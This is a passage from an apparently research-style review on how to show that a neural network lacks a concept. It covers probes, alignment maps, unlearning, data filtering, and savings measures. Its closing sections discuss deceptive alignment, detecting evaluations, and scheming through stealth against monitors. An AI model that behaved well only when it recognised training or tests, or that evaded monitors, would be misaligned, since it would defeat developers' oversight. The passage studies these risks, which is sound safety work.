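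The theorem allows absurd algorithms, such as one that chooses between "wave" and "waves" using two records. The first is whether the sentence mentions an animal. The second is whether "mentions an animal" and "has a plural subject" are both true or both false. Together, the records determine whether the subject is plural, so the algorithm always chooses the right form. Swapping only the animal record between a sentence that mentions an animal and one that doesn't makes it choose the wrong form. If a language model chooses verb forms correctly and meets the theorem's other assumptions, some map will make it match this algorithm, and mentions of animals will seem to control its verbs. The same would work with almost any other yes-or-no concept.

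### Matches to networks that cannot do the task

A map may exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and tested them on new swaps. For a trained hierarchical equality network, rotations again did much worse at the third layer, but a ten-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every layer. On a randomly initialised copy, which can't do the task, their most complex map still reached over 80%.

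They also studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the value from a prompt where the giver was in the other position should change the answer to "Kristi".

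Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. But nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. They also matched it to randomly initialised models of every size, with 100% accuracy. The small models were harder to match after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training their activations bunch together in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract with the map.

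The theorem does not cover these matches, because it assumes that the network can do the task. But the proof uses that assumption only for inputs without a swap, which suggests why the matches are still possible. After a swap, the map can supply the right answer as long as some activations produce it.

### What a failed match can rule out

If the map can be any invertible function, failing to find a match does not show that the network doesn't use a concept. A match always exists under the theorem's assumptions, so a failure only means that the search was not good enough. In the hierarchical equality network, even the nonlinear maps scored about 50% for the algorithm that uses the identity of *a*. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, because the activations do seem to encode which object *a* is.

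A low score is more informative with linear maps, because it is evidence that no linear subspace of the chosen size at that layer plays the role that the algorithm gives the concept. But it is evidence only against linear use, and the small recurrent networks that stored symbols at different scales clearly relied on information that a linear search had missed. Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma" in which linear maps can miss real encodings, but there is no principled limit on how complex a nonlinear map may be.

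Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, although they note that such models have linear features that need more than one dimension. This gives some support for using linear maps, but the support is weaker because most of the studies they cite assumed linearity from the start.

A "linear" search may cover all linear maps or only rotations, and the choice can determine whether it finds a match. In the addition network, suppose we replace the second unit, i + j + k, with its difference from the first, which is k. For the input (2, 3, 4), the first two units change from 5 and 9 to 5 and 4. If we then replace the 5 with i + j = 10 from another input and reverse the subtraction, the second unit becomes 10 + 4 = 14. The network outputs 14, as it would if it added k to a stored i + j. This map is linear and invertible but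 is not a rotation, and no rotation can produce the same match exactly. A claim that a network does not use a concept should therefore state which of the two kinds of search was done.

A search over rotations also needs an untrained network as a baseline. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried to match randomly initialised networks to the hierarchical equality algorithm. They failed with small layers, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Wide layers contain so many random directions that some happen to change the output as the algorithm predicts.

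### Interpretability illusions

Linear searches in trained networks can also find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use to carry the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping such a subspace can still change the output as if the concept had changed. They call this an interpretability illusion.

A network with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation, u, is 1 when a concept applies and −1 when it doesn't, but later layers don't use u. The other activation, v, is 0 for every ordinary input, but changing it would affect later layers. Swapping either activation alone between ordinary inputs doesn't change the output.

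Swapping along the diagonal between them does have an effect. If the base is (u, v) = (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the difference is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 1), so v changes from 0 to 1 and the output changes too. Distributed alignment search would favour the diagonal because it searches for whatever direction gives the predicted effect.

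In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree that this is a fundamental flaw. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example supports the second point, since changing v does change the output. But the network in the example does not use the concept on ordinary inputs, because v never varies there. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that a subspace is the right one, rather than rejecting subspace swaps altogether. In the example, a researcher could check whether ordinary inputs ever produce activations like (0, 1).

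Illusions weaken the case that a network uses a concept, because a high score may come from a pathway that is normally inactive. They don't weaken the case that it doesn't use the concept, since a low score means that the search found no match even though it could have used such pathways. Like any null result, a low score still needs a positive control.

### Generalisation and the complexity of the map

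An obvious objection to the theorem is that its look-up table would be useless on inputs it did not cover. Sutter and colleagues agree that it amounts to extreme overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. Yet the maps they trained worked on new swaps, including in untrained networks. The maps failed when the test prompts contained only names that had not appeared in training.

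It is therefore also useful to test the map on new names. If a model represents the order of the people separately from their names, a map that has found this variable should also work for new names such as Anna and Ben. But passing the test would not be conclusive, since a powerful map with enough training examples might learn to work out the order by itself.

Another reply is to measure how complex the map has to be. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even with random weights. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

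This resembles the earlier comparison of probes by accuracy and complexity, and it seems the most promising way to resolve the dilemma. Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy on the trained network and on untrained copies. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result intuitively appealing but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. The small Pythia models also show that training can make a match harder for reasons that may have little to do with the concept.

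The definition of the method doesn't settle how complex a map may be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), published after the theorem, still describes distributed alignment search with a learnable invertible function, without limiting it to rotations. Until researchers agree on a limit, they can use a control variable as a standard of comparison. In the hierarchical equality network, a rotation is enough to match a = b almost perfectly at the first layer, while even a ten-layer map fails for the identity of a. This is reasonable evidence that the network does not use the identity of a as the third algorithm does, even though its activations seem to contain it.

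## Testing behaviour and speed of learning

Probes, erasures and alignment maps work on a network's activations, and a badly chosen one can miss a concept or create one. A behavioural test does not depend on how the network encodes the concept. If a network solves a task that is impossible without the concept, it has the concept in some form. If it fails, it may lack the concept, but the prompt may also have been unclear, or the task may need another skill that the network lacks.

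### Tasks that require the concept

It is hard to write a task that a network can solve only by using the concept. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested language models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that people could misuse. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first has 868 questions, left after they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions, for which they hid the list of options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately.

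As with probes, the best test questions for a concept are ones on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. For subject number, one such shortcut is to match the verb to the nearest noun, which fails on "The man with the children". A model might still have memorised which verb form follows "man", so the test should also include invented nouns, and pairs such as "this sheep" and "these sheep", where the noun's ending doesn't show its number.

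### Failing for another reason

Weak models are the most likely to fail a test for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) states this problem in its title. But strong models can fail this way too.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments. Ten of the positions came with a number, the strength of the gravitational force on the planet, and the models had to predict the number for the others. The prompt didn't say what the numbers were. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's law of gravitation. All three models can state that law when asked, so their failure is no evidence that they lack it. They may not have recognised the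 numbers as forces, or they may have been unable to carry out hundreds of calculations in one answer. Telling them what the numbers were would help to distinguish these explanations.

One general method is to give the model help with everything except the concept being tested. Worked examples in the prompt can show it the answer format. If that is not enough, the researcher can train it further (fine-tune it) on a small dataset until it handles the format reliably. Both sets of examples should use a different concept. For instance, a researcher testing for subject number might use examples that require the right verb tense. If the model then chooses tenses correctly but still gets number wrong, the format is unlikely to explain the errors.

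O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this check. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Models that had trained on data without the relevant biology did well when they had the abstract. They could evidently read the question and choose an option, so missing knowledge is the best explanation for their failures without the abstract. Other models had learned the biology and then gone through circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic. These models did badly even with the abstract, so their failure without it is weak evidence about what knowledge they still had.

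Sometimes the examples have to use the concept, for instance because the model does not know what the researcher means by a label. These examples may teach the model the concept, so success no longer shows that the model had it beforehand. The relevant measure is then how many examples the model needs.

### Savings

Psychologists have a measure for this. Someone who can no longer recall a list of words may still relearn it faster than a new list. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), such savings can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss. For a network, we can define

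savings = 1 − (examples the tested model needs / examples a reference model needs)

where both models train until they reach the same accuracy on new examples, say 90%, and the reference model is a comparable network known to lack the concept.

Suppose the reference model needs 8,000 examples. If the tested model needs 400, its savings are 95%, which suggests that it already had the concept or something close to it. If it needs 7,600, its savings are 5%, which could easily be random variation between training runs. If it needs 10,000, its savings are −25%, perhaps because its developers deliberately made it hard to fine-tune.

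Unlike a probe, this test can detect a concept that is stored in the weights but that none of the test inputs activated. The result depends heavily on the reference network. An untrained network would be a poor reference for a language model because it would have to learn English along with the concept, so almost any language model would show savings close to 100% on almost any concept.

Even with a good reference, a tested model can show high savings without representing the concept. It may be a better learner, or it may represent the concept's components but not the concept itself. For example, deception is roughly the act of deliberately causing a false belief. A model that represents beliefs, falsehood and intentions might learn to label deception from 400 examples even if it had never combined them.

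To check for this, the researcher can measure savings on a control concept that neither model has learned. The control should combine similar ideas, such as causing a *true* belief by *accident*. The numbers below are again hypothetical.

| Model | Examples needed for deception | Examples needed for the control concept |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Model A | 400 | 7,600 |
| Model B | 400 | 400 |

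Both models have savings of 95% on deception. Dividing by the result for the control gives

specific savings = 1 − (400/8,000) / (7,600/8,000) ≈ 95%

for model A and 0% for model B. Model A probably had the concept of deception already. Model B learns everything of this kind quickly, so its speed is no sign that it did. It would still be wrong to call deception "not quickly learnable" for model B, because a little more training would be enough to teach it.

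### Models that behave alike but learn at different speeds

A network's learning speed also depends on how its weights are arranged, so two networks that have learned the same function can learn at different speeds from then on. For example, a network with weights a and b that outputs a × b × x gives the same output for every input when a = b = 1 as when a = 10 and b = 0.1. In one small step of gradient descent, the usual training method, a changes in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. The product ab therefore changes in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so the second network learns about 50 times as fast.

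Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, generalise this argument and apply it to the models of O'Brien and colleagues. A model trained on filtered data had relearned the missing biology more slowly than one trained on unfiltered data. Rescaling the weights in a way that left both models' behaviour unchanged could make that difference vanish or reverse. They conclude that the original difference was an artefact of how the weights happened to be arranged. That seems too strong, because they trained for only 293 updates with three random seeds, and the rescaled filtered model still scored somewhat lower on held-out questions. But their experiment shows that a single training run for each model is not enough to measure savings. A fairer comparison would try several learning rates and optimisers on each model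 and record the fewest examples that model needs under any of these settings.

Savings can also be low when a model has stored the information perfectly, as another example from the same paper shows. Suppose a model's output is its single weight, θ, which starts at 0. Each training example moves θ a tenth of the way towards the example's label. The first label is either +1 or −1, so it moves θ to 0.1 or −0.1. Fifty more examples with the label 0 then shrink θ to about 0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still reveals the first label with certainty, but relearning that label would take practically as long as learning it from scratch. In small experiments with a real language model, Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues found that recovery tended to take longer the earlier the target data had appeared in training.

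They also construct the opposite case, in which a layer's output is the same for every input, and so carries no information about the labels, but a single training step restores that information because the layer's input features are intact and only its own weights need to change. Savings therefore measure how accessible a concept is to further training, and are good evidence about what a network has stored only if the reference model is similar to it in other respects.

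### Planetary orbits and Newton's laws

The best-known attempt to show by fine-tuning that a network lacks a concept comes from Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, which describes each planet by a *state* made up of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Their test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes the whole network:

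1. Choose a linear function of the state and compute its value at one point on each of 100 orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, then have it predict the function's value for new orbits.
3. Repeat with other functions until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Check whether points with similar states receive similar predictions, as they do from an "oracle" that is given the state directly.

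The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and looked for a formula that summarised its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. For one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a collection of narrow rules of thumb rather than one physical law.

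The training data probably gave the network no reason to learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other and generated the orbits from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network that fitted ellipses could predict every position without computing a force. The force also depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The oracle received this mass, but the network could hardly have inferred it from the positions.

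The missing masses cannot fully explain the poor results. The network still did poorly in a further experiment where each system had only two bodies, with masses drawn from the same range, and where it had already received some labels from every orbit it was tested on. It also predicted forces poorly in our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered.

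*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its input. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins instead of as a number, and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Linear probes on its learned representations of the bins recovered the true coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86). Without a planet's precise position, the network could not accurately compute its distance from the sun.

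They then trained new transformers on numerical coordinates. A network that could use the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). One that could use only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In their terms, the first was Keplerian and the second Newtonian. This explains the result of Vafa and colleagues more than it refutes it, since the long-context network also preferred ellipses. The evidence that the other network is Newtonian is weaker than it looks. For short time steps, the force is nearly proportional to

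next position − 2 × current position + previous position

so a probe could find it in almost any network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) claims that fine-tuning corrupts the physics a model has learned, and recommends using linear probes on the unaltered network instead. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports that networks can encode conserved quantities such as angular momentum (R² of at least 0.8) without using them to predict the next state. It also reports that networks do use these quantities when trained on a task that requires them. A network might therefore represent a physical concept that fine-tuning on an unsuitable task does not reveal.

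Vafa and colleagues' own results on Othello raise the most serious doubt. In Othello, the state is the board, and the functions randomly assign 0 or 1 to each board. They scored how consistently a network predicts the same value for identical boards and different values for different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello with an untrained one.

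| Test | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different boards, different predictions | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: where black has more discs, top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

According to the inductive bias probe, the transformer learned nothing about the board from training on Othello. (In the four other kinds of network tested, training raised the first score and lowered the second.) But the trained transformer was much better at the ordinary questions, and the interventions on Othello-GPT had already shown that a similar network uses an internal board to choose its moves. Othello is therefore a positive control that the inductive bias probe arguably fails.

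Vafa and colleagues plausibly suggest that the networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal. The trained transformer was worse at telling two boards apart if they allowed the same moves (0.458) than if they allowed different ones (0.625). If this explanation is right, the probe measures which distinctions a network relies on when it has only 100 examples. A poor score for Newtonian mechanics means that the network does not readily generalise in Newtonian terms, which is a weaker claim than saying it lacks the concept of force.

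### Facts that came back after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, it would produce a reference model with little compute. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it does in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They first had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event helps little in dating another, so if retraining raises accuracy on the other facts, unlearning must not have removed them.

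After retraining, accuracy rose almost to its original level. For facts from the model's original training, it was at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, at strengths that did little damage to other knowledge. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already scores 25%, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is 81% of the original margin over guessing.

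As a control, Deeb and Roger used the birth years of invented people. After retraining on some of these, a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about those. Other copies of the model learned the birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original accuracy was close to 100%, these copies did barely better after retraining than the model that had never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If a method can unlearn recently taught facts, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can remove a concept learned in pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text.

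Retraining can also miss facts that are still in the network. It works if the model hides many facts in the same way, so that recovering some of them recovers the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a harder case by training a model to hide some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years still recovered from 35% to 83% after retraining. They accept that retraining could fail if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, and it does not suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into unrelated facts.

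Later work has mostly confirmed that apparent removal can be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text that contained none of the suppressed biology. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods that change the weights still rely on a model's answers to held-out questions as a sufficient measure of what it retains, and that methods applied only while the model is running may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact.

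Deeb and Roger chose not to measure how *fast* a model relearns because they saw no reliable baseline.

### Models trained on filtered data

Filtering the data before training provides such a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch and varied only the content of the text. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. A less strict version used a classifier to readmit some harmless documents in the last phase of training.

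The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the sensitive papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back.

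A filtered model is the best available reference because it lacks the concept for a known reason and is otherwise a normal, fully trained model. Untrained and unlearned models do not meet both conditions.

Work from 2026 suggests how to match the reference to the tested model. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduces performance on the removed subject more in larger models. A small filtered model is therefore a poor reference for a large one. The protein paper trains models of several sizes with several levels of filtering and measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability. *DETER* (2026),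 a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, tunes the fine-tuning learning rate and measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Tuning the learning rate also partly answers the objection of Rosati and colleagues.

No filter is perfect, and a list of terms, for example, misses documents that discuss the subject in other words. A reference that has learned part of the concept from such documents will learn the rest too quickly, so the tested model's savings come out too low and the concept looks absent. Training references with several levels of filtering can help to reveal these leaks. If references trained with stricter filters need more and more examples, the milder filters were probably letting relevant documents through. According to *DETER*, Rathi and Radford found that token-level filtering still works when some of the labels are wrong, provided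 that the model trains for long enough, so a few leaks may not ruin the reference.

A filter can also remove too much. Many of the discarded documents were presumably about ordinary biology, and a reference model without that background would learn the sensitive part slowly. This inflates the tested model's savings. A control concept from the same field would reveal the problem, because the reference model would be slow to learn that too.

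Scores can also rise without relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology texts, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A count of the examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy should therefore use a test without such shortcuts.

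Even after a filter removes every mention of a concept, the remaining data can contain enough information to infer it. Rosati and colleagues point out that safe data can support a task even when that task's own data have been removed. A model that has never seen the word "grandmother" could still combine "mother" and "parent" to form the concept. This problem doesn't arise for a fact such as an invented person's birth year, because nothing else in the data implies it.

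Most concepts that matter for an AI system's goals are much more like the widespread concept "grandmother" than a specific fact such as a birth year. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that the filtering did not consistently make harmful behaviour harder to restore. Deception appears in novels, news reports, court records and children's stories, and a model trained with all of it removed would be very strange. For such a widespread concept, there may be no good reference model, which would make it impossible to calculate meaningful savings from the number of examples a network needs.

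## Judging claims that a weak model cannot hold a goal

Some arguments in AI safety go from a missing concept to a missing goal:

1. A model can have a goal about X only if it represents X.
2. This weak model does not represent X.
3. The model therefore cannot have a goal about X.

The concept in question is often the model's own situation, such as the fact that its developers are training or testing it. A model that did not represent this could hardly plan to behave well only until the training or testing ended.

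### The dispute over deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves as its developers want during training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger calls this the default outcome of machine learning. He distinguishes it from ordinary dishonesty, such as when a language model copies a common human bug despite knowing how to write the function correctly. A deceptively aligned model has an ulterior motive, and it has to understand that it is in training to act on that motive.

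Both sides accept that requirement, but they disagree about whether a model would understand its situation before or after acquiring the goal its developers intended.

Those who consider deceptive alignment very unlikely point out that almost none of the text in pretraining is about the model that is reading it, so knowing that it is a model in training would not help it predict the next word. A model would need both this knowledge and long-term goals to become deceptive. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve results immediately, so it would not develop one of these just because it would be useful once the model had the other. Pretraining does teach the model about following instructions and about ethics. When later training gives the model goals, those goals can be based on these ideas before the model has everything it needs for deception.

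*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues the opposite (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). Some of the text that a language model learns to predict is about gradient descent, so the model would learn how training works. Once it realised that it was in training, most goals would give it a reason to behave as training intends. Training would also correct its goal more slowly over time, because a goal that agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases leaves only 1% of cases to learn from. The essay describes models that are not robustly aligned as in a sense already deceptive, but says they "just don't know how to do it yet".

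The optimists also expect that developers could speed up the correction with examples on which the model's goal and the intended goal favour different actions. The essay replies that a deceptive model would do well on these examples too, so they might only teach it more about what its developers want.

A model might explain gradient descent well when asked, yet never connect it with its own answers or represent that it is itself being trained this way. The optimistic argument requires only that this connection be missing. But a model that has learned how developers train chatbots, and whose prompt identifies it as a chatbot, may need only one inference to conclude that it is trained this way too.

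The order in which a model learns things may have little effect on the finished model. Hubinger contrasts two views of training. On the first, the path training takes matters. Some evidence for this comes from copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. On the second, training finds much the same simple solution whatever happens early on. For example, some networks trained on arithmetic do badly for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm. Hubinger leans slightly towards the second view. If that is right, showing that a model lacked a concept early in training would be only weak evidence that the finished model lacks it.

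### Goals that do without the concept

A model that lacks a concept can still have a goal that leads to the same behaviour as a goal involving that concept. Hubinger mentions an agent that was meant to learn to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. It may have had no goal about coins, but nobody could have told the difference during training.

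The same could happen with evaluations. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a prompt is laid out like an exam question, and badly otherwise. It need not have any concept of evaluation, yet its test results would be just as misleading as those of a model that was deliberately hiding something. This is consistent with the premise that a goal about X requires the concept X, but it makes the conclusion less reassuring, because a goal about a correlate of X may be just as dangerous.

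A model may have a harmful tendency without having a goal about X. Chalmers points out that sycophancy is more like a character trait, and a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Likewise, if training rewarded answers that happened to mislead people, a model could mislead them regularly without representing deception.

A prompt can also supply something that the model would not have produced by itself. For example, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained rarely treated harmful requests as evaluations until the system prompt stated that they were. That model already had the concept of an evaluation and needed only the information that it was in one. A model without the concept would need an explanation in terms of concepts it did have. If users or other AI systems might provide that explanation, a test that omits it is not enough to show that the model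 could not acquire the goal during use.

A more basic limitation is that probes suit beliefs better than goals. To train a probe for a belief-like state, researchers label inputs by what is true in the world. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend this to goals without an independent way of knowing what a system's goals are. Finding the relevant concepts in the activations wouldn't be enough to identify a goal either, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

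This limitation matters less for claims of absence. If propositions consist of concepts, a model that lacks a concept cannot have any attitude that involves it, so researchers don't need to tell a goal from a belief. But the limitation also means that they cannot check the conclusion by probing for the goal itself, and have to rely on the evidence that the concept is missing.

### Evaluation awareness in small and large models

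The concept that a prompt comes from a test is useful for trying out the argument, because several groups have probed for it in models of different sizes. Most of them follow the method of Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used the difference in average activations between tests and deployment (ordinary use) as the probe at each layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. The later studies mostly use 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them evaluations, and report the AUROC at the best layer.

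Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They report that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. If so, a small enough model should have very little of it.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873. Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out because of suspected contamination, and their appendix shows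 that Qwen did not fit the trend. Manek found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts.

The largest comparison also gives little evidence that small models lack the concept. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 14 probe results for models of up to 2 billion parameters average 0.72 (ranging from 0.66 to 0.86), and the 22 for larger models average 0.73. Size made more difference when they asked models directly whether a conversation came from an evaluation. Models of up to 2 billion parameters were near chance, while the best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714 (human annotators reached 0.819). Even when models were asked directly, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, whereas training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17.

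### What the probes may be detecting

These scores could come from something that correlates with evaluation. Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions, which ordinary users rarely write. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When another model rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in formal language without changing their layout had almost no effect.

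When she included both layouts in both classes during training, the error rate on the rewritten requests dropped to 7.2%. The new probe also correctly classified 100% of a set of conversational test prompts. But these prompts were all opening lines from a single dataset of dialogues, and such a line need not reveal that it belongs to a test, so the results don't show that the probe had found evaluation awareness. It may have learned to recognise that dataset and the style of the model that rewrote the requests.

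One of Manek's results suggests that a probe may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary requests fairly well by vocabulary alone. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probe was at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of 48 layers. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention heads, so this probe apparently read the vectors for individual words before the network had combined any of them. Averaging those vectors over the prompt still gave an AUROC of 0.754. Manek suggests that larger models may encode evaluation more abstractly and make it available earlier. A simpler explanation is that tests and ordinary requests use different words.

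A comparison with an untrained network would help here, ideally one that keeps the trained word vectors and has random weights everywhere else. The studies mostly used other controls:

| Study | Models | Parameters (billions) | Probe results | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 | 70 | see text | prompt length, special tokens, random directions |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 15 | 0.27–70 | rise with size (shown only as a plot) | different chat templates for one model |
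| Devbunova | 1 | 8 | 94.5% false alarms on reformatted requests | layout, length, formality |
| Manek | 11 | 0.5–32 | AUROC 0.586–0.873 | tests for memorised prompts |
| Nayan and colleagues | 35 | 0.5–14 | AUROC 0.595–0.860 | reworded prompts, layout |

Random directions are a weaker control than an untrained network. They can show that the probe's direction is better than an arbitrary one, but not that the information came from training.

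Low scores are also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.707 for the transferred direction in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. A logistic regression probe trained on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset itself reached 0.996 on held-out prompts. Someone who relied on the transferred direction would have badly underestimated how much the activations reveal about where a prompt came from, though the better probe may rely partly on the prompts' style.

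### Whether anyone has shown the concept to be absent

None of these studies shows that evaluation awareness is absent from a small model. Linear probes did about as well on small models as on large ones, which is evidence against "not decodable". "Not learned" remains open without untrained baselines. To support "not used", someone would have to erase the concept from a small model and find that its behaviour stayed the same. Testing "not quickly learnable" requires a reference model known to lack the concept, and the studies don't include one.

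It is still possible that small models represent only correlates of evaluation. Nayan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine the probe's direction in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. No single feature matched the direction closely (the highest cosine similarity was about 0.2), and most of the features that differed between tests and ordinary use seemed to respond to formatting. They treat this analysis as exploratory. When they asked models to classify prompts whose layout and purpose varied independently, the same model scored highest, but its score was only 0.622.

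Recognising tests also differs from having the concept that deceptive alignment requires. A model can have the concept of being tested and still fail to notice a particular test, just as someone who knows what a forgery is can be fooled by a good one. A model can also tell test questions from ordinary requests without representing that *it* is the one being tested, or that its answers could lead to changes in its weights. A model's success or failure on the Situational Awareness Dataset is therefore weak evidence of whether it has the concept that deceptive alignment requires.

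### Arguing from failed tests

A developer might avoid these difficulties by arguing from behaviour. To scheme against its developers, a model would need situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and stealth (the ability to act without a monitor noticing). If the model fails good tests of these abilities, the developer can argue that it is unable to scheme, whatever its activations contain. This argument does not rule out that the model holds a goal it cannot pursue, but it may be enough for deciding whether to deploy one particular weak model.

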